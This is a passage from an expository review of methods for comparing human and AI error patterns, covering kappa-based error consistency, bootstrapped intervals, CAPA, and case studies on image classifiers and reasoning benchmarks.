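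Dropping the items that nearly everyone gets right is a drawback when the aim is to test a benchmark, because kappa then can't reflect a model's failures on trivial items.

### How many items a reliable figure needs

Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval with every kappa and calculate it by *bootstrapping*:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many items as the original. Keep the person's and the model's results on each item together.
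2. Calculate kappa for the sample.
3. Repeat this a large number of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the 100-item example, a standard large-sample formula gives a range for kappa of roughly 0.15 to 0.60, so the overlap could be anything from slight to large. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the range would be about 0.30 to 0.45. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per answerer, and their reanalysis of earlier work concluded that many reported differences between image models were not statistically significant.

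Small samples also bias the results when accuracy is very high. If a model misses two of 100 items, about 13% of the bootstrap samples contain neither. Kappa is zero or undefined in those samples, so the results tend to fall below the true value.

To compare two models on the same items, an evaluator should calculate the difference between their kappas in each bootstrap sample. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that this gives a narrower interval for the difference than one would expect from the models' separate intervals. Two models therefore aren't necessarily equally close to people even if their separate intervals overlap.

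Resampling only the items can't show how much the result would change with different people. Athreya and Malladi tested models on 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had already identified, and they treated the people's answers as fixed. With so few people, the choice of participants could matter as much as the choice of items. An evaluator could resample the people too, although ten is a small number to draw from.

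### Looking only at the items a model missed

A simpler approach is to calculate people's accuracy on the items a model got wrong. In the first example, the person is right on 50% of the items the model missed and 87.5% of the items it got right. The gap of 37.5 percentage points equals kappa, as it always does when the person and the model are equally accurate.

Kappa and human accuracy on the model's errors give different impressions when the model is more accurate than the person. In one example, a model with 95% accuracy misses five items, and the person gets all five wrong but 84% of the rest right. The model therefore fails only where the person does, which is hard to tell from the kappa of 0.35. Human accuracy on the model's errors is probably the better measure for checking whether a model that has overtaken people fails on items they find hard.

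This measure leaves out the 15 items that the person missed and the model got right, so it can't show whether the two find the same items hard in general. It also has to be compared with overall human accuracy. If people score 50% on the items a model gets wrong, that suggests those items are harder for people too if they score 80% overall, but not if they score 50% overall. A very accurate model makes few errors, so its result depends on only a handful of items.

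### Correlating accuracy across items

When many people answer each item, an evaluator can correlate the share who got it right with a model's results. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight models on 851 questions about charts and graphs. Each model answered every question ten times, so its result on a question could also be a share. The models' results correlated somewhat with people's, but no model's correlation came close to the one between two groups of people.

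Correlation ignores the overall level of accuracy. If a model's success rate is exactly 30 percentage points below the human rate on every item, the correlation is perfect. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis because it isn't a suitable measure of agreement. But ignoring the level is an advantage if the question is only whether the same items are relatively hard for people and models.

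A difference in accuracy can still limit the correlation. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the correlation between the model at 95% and the person at 80% can be at most 0.46, compared with a limit of 0.35 for kappa. When the two accuracies are equal, correlation and kappa are identical.

Averaging over groups of items before correlating can make a model look much more like people. When Verma and colleagues grouped the questions by task, such as reading off a value or doing arithmetic, GPT-4V's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.94. When they grouped them by graph type, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant. The 0.94 correlation is based on only six averages. It shows that the same broad tasks were hard for both, but the model and the people could have missed entirely different questions within each task.

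Some of the responses Verma and colleagues collected were also unusable, such as text where the question asked for a number. Only 32% of one model's responses were valid, and no model exceeded 83%. If invalid responses count as errors, a model can be marked wrong because of trouble with the answer format rather than the item, which is an example of Messick's construct-irrelevant difficulty. If the evaluator drops them, the comparison may leave out the items that were hardest for the model. Verma and colleagues report results both ways. Athreya and Malladi exclude unusable answers, which were rare for most of their models.

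### Comparing which wrong option they chose

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, use an exam to show what this misses. Two students who fail the same question may have nothing else in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading. Likewise, mistaking a bear for a cat is a different kind of error from mistaking it for a book.

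Their measure, *misclassification agreement*, is Cohen's kappa for the options the two answerers chose, calculated only on the items both got wrong. In the first example, it would use just ten items.

Its correction for chance is also too small when there are few options. Suppose an NLI benchmark has equal numbers of its three labels, and on every shared error the person and the model each choose at random between the two wrong labels. They will agree half the time. But because each label makes up a third of their answers, the formula puts chance agreement at only one third, and misclassification agreement comes out at 0.25 instead of zero. With 16 options, as in some image tests, the same random choices would give less than 0.005. With two options the measure is useless, because a person and a model that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer.

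*Choice consistency* is Cohen's kappa calculated on the options chosen across all items. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models' answers with the combined answers of four people. The questions were about the goals, beliefs and next actions of the person wearing the camera in first-person videos. Choice consistency was highest on the questions about goals.

Li and colleagues say that this partly reflects higher accuracy on those questions. To estimate how large the effect could be, suppose that people score 90% and a model 80% on three-option questions about goals, and that people score 70% and the model 50% on four-option questions about beliefs. These are close to the accuracies in the study. If their errors are unrelated and the answers are spread evenly over the options, choice consistency will be about 0.60 for goals and 0.20 for beliefs. The formula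 corrects for how often people and models choose each option position, but not for the agreement that comes from both being right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built this second correction into a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). They designed it to compare models with one another, but it also works for a model and a person. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that two answerers give to option k, then

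observed agreement = (1/N) Σ Σ pₖqₖ,

expected agreement = āb̄ + (1 − ā)(1 − b̄) × average of 1/(K − 1),

where the observed agreement sums over all options and items, ā and b̄ are the average probabilities that the two give to the gold label, and K is the number of options on an item. CAPA then uses the same final formula as kappa. For a person who gives one answer, the chosen option has a probability of 1 and the others 0.

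The expected agreement assumes that independent answerers spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues don't use the frequency of each option letter, because the order of the options in each question is arbitrary. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

The next table uses the first example again, now with four options per item. The person and the model still get the same ten items wrong, but how often they choose the same wrong option varies across the table. The calculation of choice consistency assumes that each answerer chooses the four positions equally often.

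| On the ten shared errors, they choose | Error consistency | Choice consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same wrong option | 0.375 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| the same one a third of the time | 0.375 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| never the same one | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

If their errors were entirely unrelated, choice consistency would still be 0.54, while CAPA would be zero.

CAPA has a different problem. Because it uses probabilities, it can be low when two answerers are uncertain, even if they are identical. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two items with two options each. Model 1 gives the first option a probability of 90% on one item and 80% on the other, and Model 2 gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is right on one item and wrong on the other. Both models prefer the first option each time, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21. Goel and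 colleagues consider this more accurate because the models differ in confidence. But CAPA is only 0.49 even between Model 1 and an exact copy of itself, because two answers sampled from the same uncertain model often differ. Using only the chosen options avoids this problem.

Even then, one wrong option may be much more tempting than the others. Two answerers who both choose it will agree more often than expected by chance under CAPA, but this might be because of the question rather than any special similarity between them. Calculating CAPA between pairs of people on the same items would show how much of this agreement is normal.

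### How consistent people are with one another

A model's kappa with people is high or low relative to how much people overlap with one another. Athreya and Malladi found an average kappa of 0.489 across the 45 pairs among ten people who identified silhouettes, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a kappa of 0.375 on that task would have reached about 77% of the human average, and would have overlapped with a typical person more than some people overlapped with each other.

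This human-human figure is often called a *ceiling*. People score below 1 with one another because they know different things, guess differently and make random mistakes. If random mistakes are the only source of error and every item is equally easy, two people will have a kappa of about zero even if they reason in the same way. So Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they say that zero error consistency implies different strategies. A low kappa between a model and people is evidence of different strategies only if people have a higher kappa with one another on the same items.

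Verma and colleagues estimated the ceiling for correlations by splitting the human participants into two halves and correlating the halves' accuracy on each item. Half a panel gives noisier results than a full one, so they adjusted the correlation r upward with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.6, the estimated correlation between two full panels is 0.75. This is the result expected from another equally noisy panel, but a model that predicted the true difficulty of every item without noise could reach √0.75, or about 0.87.

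Human-human and model-human figures may also differ just because of accuracy. Klein and colleagues observe that people's accuracies tend to be closer to one another's than to a model's, so the highest possible kappa tends to be higher for human pairs. Two people at 80% can reach a kappa of 1, but a model at 95% can't exceed 0.35 with either of them. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by how closely they resemble the brain, divides each model's error consistency by the human-human figure. This makes different tests easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for a gap in accuracy. A fairer comparison would use pairs of people whose accuracies differ by about as much as the model's and the person's do, if the panel includes such pairs.

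### One person or a crowd

A model's score for how closely its errors match people's can differ greatly depending on whether it is compared with individuals or with a crowd. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with two options each. On 80 items, 90% of people answer correctly. On the other 20, the wrong answer is tempting and only 40% answer correctly. Within each group of items, people's errors are independent. A model misses exactly the 20 tempting items, so it and the average person both answer 80% of the benchmark correctly.

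| Comparison | Observed overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| The model and one person | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| One person and the majority answer of a large crowd | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| The model and the majority answer of a large crowd | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Individual people miss some of the easy items and get some of the tempting ones right. These variations cancel out in a large crowd, so the majority is wrong on exactly the 20 items that the model misses. The model's score of 1.00 against the crowd should be compared with the 0.50 between one person and the crowd, not the 0.25 between two people. The model still scores above this human ceiling because it misses none of the easy items.

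Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Without the 20 tempting items, the two people's kappa would be zero. Kappas from different benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the same people and models took them.

The crowd makes much less difference to kappa if the evaluator keeps the share of people who were right on each item instead of reducing it to a majority answer. Athreya and Malladi calculate the observed overlap as the average of

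mᵢpᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(1 − pᵢ),

where mᵢ is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the share of people who got it right. This is the same as calculating the overlap with each person and then averaging, so in the example it gives 0.84 and a kappa of 0.50. *LAION-C* (2025), an image-recognition benchmark, compares each model with a single list of all the human responses, which amounts to nearly the same thing if everyone answers every item. In Athreya and Malladi's data, the two ways of calculating kappa never differed by more than 0.013 for any of 45 models. The small differences arise because some people were more accurate than others.

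Correlating a model's results with the share of people who got each item right is more like comparing the model with the majority than with one person. In the example, the model's correlation is 1.00 with that share and 0.50 with one person. Athreya and Malladi report a correlation of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the silhouettes, although none of their models had a kappa above 0.59.

Averaging can hide noise in a model's answers too. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) asked models two-option questions about made-up words, three times each, and compared the majority answer with each human participant's choice. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in the other. Random guessing would do so on 25% of items. A majority vote reduces these inconsistent answers to one choice per item, while each person's answers still include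 their slips. To find out how much of a low score is due to the model's own inconsistency, an evaluator could calculate the model's error consistency between two separate runs and report it alongside the human-human figure.

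## Do image classifiers make the mistakes that people make?

Researchers first used error consistency to study image classifiers, which are models that name the main object in a picture. The usual test of "object recognition" was ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. By 2020, networks trained on it were about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, at around 96% with 16 categories to choose from. That left few errors to compare, so Geirhos and colleagues turned to three sets of altered images that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment:

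- 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin
- 160 line drawings, which an edge detector produced from photographs
- 160 black silhouettes

Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen standard networks classified the same images.

On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Kappa between people and networks was also close to zero on the line drawings. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors only on the silhouettes. In all three experiments, errors overlapped more between networks than between people. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks with quite different designs.

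Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. But the networks were so much less accurate than people that kappa could hardly have been high. The table gives average accuracies from the paper's list of individual results, and the highest kappa those averages allow.

| Images | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
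|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

ResNet-50's kappa of 0.068 on the cue-conflict images is more than half of the possible maximum. A high kappa was possible only on the silhouettes, where some networks came closer to people. The values near zero therefore mostly reflect the gap in accuracy. That gap is serious in itself, because ResNet-50 recognized only 14% of the line drawings and people recognized most of them at a glance.

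The cue-conflict accuracies also depend on the convention that only the shape counts as correct. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that the image supports either answer. The convention follows human behavior, because when people name one of the two objects, they name the shape 96% of the time. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds that many of these images show neither the shape nor the texture clearly, and that both people and models struggle to recognize them.

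### More training data and more distortions

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. The sets included the earlier three, along with sketches, blurred and rotated images, and images with added noise. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, again seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

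Most of the models that came closest to people had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. They included CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, and SWSL, a standard type of network that learned from 940 million. On sketches, a few such models were the first whose errors overlapped more with those of people than with those of standard networks. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student trained on 300 million images and was more accurate than people overall, yet its errors overlapped little with theirs.

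On five of the seventeen image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, models had surpassed people in accuracy, and the more accurate models did not have a higher kappa with people.

The limits on kappa would produce some of this pattern by themselves, because the highest possible kappa rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls once the model exceeds it. So the correlation on the five sets is weaker evidence than it seems that better models see more like people do.

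In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues reanalyzed the same data after grouping the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. CLIP-style models were the most consistently close to people, but none overlapped with people as much as two people overlap with each other. The models looked more human in their choice of wrong answers. When a model and a person both misclassified a moderately distorted image, several models chose the same wrong category as the person almost as often as two people do.

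### Which rankings survive resampling

Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the 2021 results to see which conclusions were stable. The main conclusion, that people overlap more with one another than models do with people, was stable. But resampling can't show how much of that gap comes from the mismatch in accuracy.

The ranking of the models was less certain. Each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking. Klein and colleagues compared the original order with the order in each bootstrap sample using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 6% of pairs switched order in a typical sample, or about 80 of the 1,326 pairs among the 52 models. A model near the top is probably better than one near the bottom, but a difference of a few places is only weak evidence that one model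 is better than another.

This matters for Brain-Score, which measures error consistency on the 2021 images. A CLIP-type model came first on that measure, but the intervals for the models below it were so wide that any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to estimate these intervals from the published scores.

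The scores also depend on how Brain-Score presents the images. It adds a gray border that shrinks the picture, so its error consistencies don't match those from the original procedure.

A high overall Brain-Score doesn't guarantee human-like errors, either. CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the visual system, once led the Brain-Score ranking. Geirhos and colleagues found that its kappa with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, while its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. A model can rank high without sharing people's errors because most parts of Brain-Score measure something else, such as how well the model predicts the activity of neurons.

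### Blurring the model's view

Some of the difference between people and models comes from what each can see. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) starts with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify images. Its kappa with people on the 2021 images was 0.31, the highest any model had reached, and those researchers suspected that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

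Wolff and colleagues took a large CLIP-style model and, without retraining it, showed it images with the same loss of detail. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people.

Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the human average. Adding errors at random would have lowered kappa, so the blur must have shifted the model's errors toward images that people also miss. Wolff and colleagues think this is because the human visual system picks up little fine detail in 200 milliseconds. They chose the blur's strength using the same human answers they scored the model against, which favors the result. But a filter based on much older measurements of human vision did almost as well, with a kappa of 0.365.

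If this is right, some of the errors in these experiments came more from the short viewing time than from how people recognize objects, and people with more time would make fewer of them. A low kappa with the original images would also be partly due to a difference in input, so it would be weaker evidence of a difference in strategy.

### Distortions that models had not seen

Models trained on web images have probably seen many blurred and noisy pictures, so the older distortions no longer test how they handle unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* therefore uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches from other images. Nineteen people classified 11,400 images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The table compares their accuracy with the highest model accuracy in the paper's main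 results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers (image patches) | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Averaged over all six, the best single model scored 67.5% and the best person 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0%.

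*LAION-C* reports that models' error consistency (kappa) with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in its figure, but from 0 to 0.4 in its main text. It takes this to suggest that the best models use different strategies from people. The data can't support much of a conclusion either way, because only one person saw each image, so there is no human-human kappa for comparison. On the checkerboard images, a model with 98.6% accuracy couldn't have a kappa above 0.03 with the average person, even if all its errors were on images that people missed.

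The values also aren't comparable with the 2021 ones, although the paper says the two ranges match. It appears to calculate each model's kappa over all the images at once, from barely distorted to nearly unrecognizable. Mixing easy and hard images like this raises kappa. The 2021 study calculated kappa separately at each distortion strength and then averaged the results.

### Vision-language models

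A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model, so it can answer questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to many such models. When the models named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 53% to 74% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Rewording the prompt alone moved one model's rate of shape choices between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two objects. Its "errors" on these images therefore depended partly on how it interpreted the question.

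Much of the error pattern comes from the image network. Five versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, had kappas of 0.67 to 0.77 with the image network they were built on, even though each also included a language model.

More recent models have come much closer to people, at least on silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the average person, who got 71.9% right. Four models had a kappa with people at least as high as the 0.489 between people: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493).

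Athreya and Malladi emphasize that the other 30 models with above-human accuracy fell short of the human average for kappa. But kappa also varied widely among people, from 0.313 to 0.616 when each person was compared with the other nine. Of the 23 commercial models, 22 fall within that range, so by this standard their errors are about as typical as those of at least one person in the group.

Newer versions of Claude Opus didn't reliably match people's mistakes more closely. Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.329 and Opus 4.8 had 0.389, compared with 0.59 for Opus 4.6, although both newer versions were slightly more accurate. With only 80 images, a few answers can change a model's kappa substantially. If Opus 4.6 had correctly named one more silhouette that only two of the ten people recognized, its kappa would have dropped to about 0.56. The highest of 45 noisy values is also likely to be partly due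 to luck.

An older network, ResNet-50, did surprisingly well in Athreya and Malladi's test. It recognized 74% of the silhouettes, compared with 54% in 2020, and its kappa was 0.315. Athreya and Malladi compared the network's internal representation of each silhouette with those of the other 80 and chose the category with the most similar examples, rather than using the network's own answers. The network had evidently kept more information about shape than its answers reflected, so part of the 2020 failure was in how it turned that information into a category.

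### What the name "object recognition" covers

We can learn little about whether the benchmark's name fits by comparing errors on ordinary photographs. The 2020 study included some, but only two people classified them, and both they and the networks made few mistakes. Some of those apparent mistakes may be correct answers, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, although fewer would be wrong with only 16 broad categories. The networks' high accuracy is reasonable evidence that they can name objects in photographs like the ones they trained on.

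In 2020, networks with high ImageNet scores usually didn't recognize line drawings of objects such as chairs. Their scores therefore measured something narrower than a general ability to recognize objects, which depended on the textures and other details of photographs.

That criticism applies much less to recent models. Where they are more accurate than people, the two mostly disagree on images that the model gets right and people get wrong. Some of these successes may still not be object recognition. At the highest setting, the stickers in *LAION-C* cover about 92% of the object, and the paper suggests that models may use what remains of the background. A model that answers "boat" because there is water in the image is right without recognizing a boat. Human answers can't settle this, because we would expect people to fail when the object is hidden. A more direct test would be to cover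 the object completely and see how often the model still names it.

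## Do language models fail on the reasoning questions that people fail?

Several studies from 2026 report that language models fail on the everyday reasoning questions that people fail, but wrong labels could account for part of what they found. The gold label of a reasoning item is harder to check than the label of a photograph, because it is often just one person's opinion about which answer makes more sense. If that opinion is wrong, people and models can both give the better answer and be marked wrong, so they seem to share a mistake.

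### The same 160 stories

Arthur gave 160 Abductive NLI items to 120 people and eight language models, seven of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each person answered 40 items, so each item received about 30 human answers. One item begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The answer labeled correct is that Alec's phone started ringing during a performance, and the other option is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

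People averaged 78.8%. Every model did better, from 82.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 89.4% for DeepSeek-R1. People scored 82.5% on the items that R1 got right, but only 47.8% on the ones it missed. The other models showed a similar pattern. Across items, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjusting for item length.

Arthur concludes that people and models are sensitive to the same difficulties. Arthur also argues that the models can't simply have memorized the items, because then they would have scored close to 100%, and that their human-like errors suggest they are reasoning about the problems.

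R1 missed only 17 items, so the 47.8% is an average over very few. Each item has two options, and on average about half of the people chose the one marked wrong. If people split about evenly on all 17 items, the items are probably ambiguous or very hard. But the average would be almost the same if 10% of people chose the gold label on half of the items and 85% did on the other half. In that case, about eight of the labels would probably be wrong.

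### Ten wrong labels would be enough

Suppose that ten of the 160 gold labels are wrong. On every item, a person picks the better explanation 83% of the time and a model picks it 95% of the time, and their slips are unrelated. The model will miss 5% of the 150 items with correct labels, or 7.5 items. It will also lose the point on 95% of the other ten, or 9.5 items. That makes 17 misses, as many as R1 had. People's accuracy on those 17 is

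(7.5 × 0.83 + 9.5 × 0.17)/17 ≈ 46%.

| | Example | Arthur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| People's accuracy on all items | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| People's accuracy where the model was right | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong | 46.1% | 47.8% |

The example has three adjustable numbers, so the close match isn't evidence that ten labels are wrong. But the example shows that a gap of this size can arise when people and models have no difficulties in common. If eight models with the same average accuracy as Arthur's all behaved this way, the correlation across items would be about 0.8, which is higher than Arthur found.

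Ten is also realistic. When Nie and colleagues re-annotated the same benchmark's development set, the majority rejected 10.64% of the original labels. At that rate, most people would reject the labels of about 17 of Arthur's items, although the rate may differ in the test set, which Arthur's items came from. A model that always gave the majority answer would then score about 89%, the same as R1.

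R1 probably didn't follow the majority on every item, though. If it had, it would have missed only items on which human accuracy was below 50%. For average human accuracy on those items to be as high as 47.8%, nearly all of them would have to be close to an even split. R1's 17 misses are more likely a mixture of wrong labels, ambiguous items and real mistakes.

### What new answers would show

To separate these, an evaluator could mix the 17 items that R1 missed with a similar number that it got right, and give them all to a large new panel. Arthur's participants had to answer quickly, so the new panel should have no time limit.

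If a clear majority rejects a gold label, R1's answer to that item should count as correct. If the panel splits evenly again, neither answer should be called an error. If most people choose the gold label once they have time to think, then R1 and the people in Arthur's experiment did share a mistake. The evaluator could then correct the labels, drop the evenly split items and recalculate people's accuracy on the items that R1 got right and on those it got wrong. Arthur's conclusion would be much stronger if a large gap remained between the two. Arthur has posted the data, and about 30 answers per item are enough to spot labels that most people reject, but not to decide close cases.

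One of Arthur's follow-up tests suggests that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, with low and high reasoning effort. On the 52 items that people found hardest, it matched the gold label 28 times with low effort and 36 times with high effort. More reasoning should lead a model away from a wrong label, so at least some of these items probably have correct labels that take work to reach. But ten of the 52 labels could still be wrong.

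A model that had memorized the gold labels would reproduce them even where they are wrong, so R1's misses suggest that it hadn't memorized the labels for those questions.

### Everyday questions about cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models two-option questions about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer marked correct is "colder". In another, Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location.

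People were right 71% of the time. R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but their results matched people's less closely than those of weaker models did. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that scored 61%, matched people best. When Studdiford and Lupyan averaged the 433 questions into 22 groups by topic and format, Gemma's results correlated with people's at 0.89. As with the questions about charts, averaging made the match look closer, and within the groups it was only moderate.

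A human accuracy of 71% on such simple questions could mean that many participants weren't paying attention. To check this, Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group and repeated the questions each person got wrong. People's accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and those who missed a question the first time were much more likely to miss it again. The paper doesn't explain the basis for this comparison, since it describes repeating only the questions people had missed. Still, people clicking at random wouldn't answer this consistently, so inattention is unlikely to be the main cause.

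The repeat test can't rule out wrong labels, because someone who has a good reason to reject a gold label will probably reject it twice. In the paper's list of 11 sample questions, two of the answers look wrong:

- A box is east of Ali, who turns around. The list gives the correct answer as west, although the box hasn't moved.
- Milwaukee is south of Mark, who goes west. The options are that Mark is northeast or southeast of Milwaukee, and the list gives northeast. Mark is actually to the northwest.

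These may be misprints that didn't affect the scoring. But if the first one did, the people and models who understood the question lost a point.

Other labels are open to argument. In the question about the stove, 79% of people correctly said that coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when the question mentioned stew instead. Taken literally, stew on a table cools whatever happens to the stove. But people usually turn on a stove to cook something, so someone who hears about a stew and a stove together may assume that the stew is about to go on it. Coffee suggests this much less strongly. If so, people and models are making the same sensible guess about what the speaker means, and both are marked wrong under the gold label. An evaluator could test this by adding that the stew stays on the table. Participants in the second group also had to justify their answers, which might show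 how they read the question.

Some of the mistakes seem to be real. People were about twice as likely to say a table got wet when an empty teapot fell over on it as when an empty jar did. An empty teapot can't wet a table, so a wrong label can't explain the difference. The paper contradicts itself about whether the models did the same.

### Switching off parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan think people and models answer these questions by matching patterns. A reasoner with an abstract understanding of compass directions should do equally well whether the object to the north is a city or a painting. Pattern matching depends on the object, and both people and models did better with distant cities than with nearby objects.

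To look for the cause inside the models, they studied attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each question, write three versions that change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a painting to a mountain, and three that change something that should, such as north to south.
2. Run the model on the original question, but replace one head's activity with its activity from a changed version. Measure how much this shifts the model's preference between the two answers.
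3. Rank the heads by whether irrelevant details or relevant changes affect them more.
4. Switch off the highest-ranked heads of each kind and see how well the model's answers still match people's.

Switching off the attention heads that responded to irrelevant details reduced the match with people much more than switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off the heads that responded to relevant changes reduced it less than switching off random ones. The main contrast also held across 15 models combined.

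This is good evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. But switching off those heads may affect more than the human-like part of the model's behavior, because accuracy also dropped more than in the other conditions. The heads that respond to irrelevant details tend to be in earlier layers, so later parts of the model may rely on their output for many purposes. The random heads could come from any layer, so choosing them from the same layers would make the comparison fairer.

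The experiment also provides evidence only about models. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't inspect people's mental representations in the same way. They infer from people's answers, including their consistent errors and sensitivity to details, that people match patterns. They don't claim that people or models are incapable of abstract reasoning.

### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

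Wrong labels are less of a problem when a rule determines the answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied errors on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are no options to choose from, so a wrong answer can reveal a lot about the rule the solver had in mind.

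In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. In the most frequent wrong answer, the rightmost shape turned red instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues tried to find a short program that produced each wrong answer. They gave a language model the wrong answer and a program for the correct rule, and had it change up to two, four or eight lines, with five attempts at each limit. They kept a changed program only if running it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors that remained after they removed likely mouse slips and copies of the displayed grids. For the models, they found one for 51% to 63% of errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

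The programs suggest that people and models make similar mistakes. Both tend to use a rule that is simpler than the correct one. The editing method favors short programs because it can't add lines, but the programs it produced for wrong answers were still shorter than those it produced for correct answers. People and models also settle on rules that fit only some of the examples. Their most common mistake is to use the correct operation but base it on the wrong feature, as in the puzzle with the rightmost shape.

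A program that reproduces a person's answer isn't necessarily the rule they used. When LeGris and colleagues tested the method on artificial errors with known programs, it found the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. A language model also sorted the programs into error types, and it chose the right type for at most 76% of the artificial errors. About half of the human errors have no program, and these may be the ones that differ most from the models' errors.

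They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using only how often each basic operation had been added to or removed from the correct program. The AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen model error as more model-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. With all models pooled, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the type of classifier, so human and model errors differ detectably but overlap a great deal.

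| | Accuracy | Errors based on the wrong feature | AUC against human errors | Model errors used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 | 197 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 | 236 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 49% | 0.68–0.69 | 714 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 43% | 0.74–0.77 | 991 |
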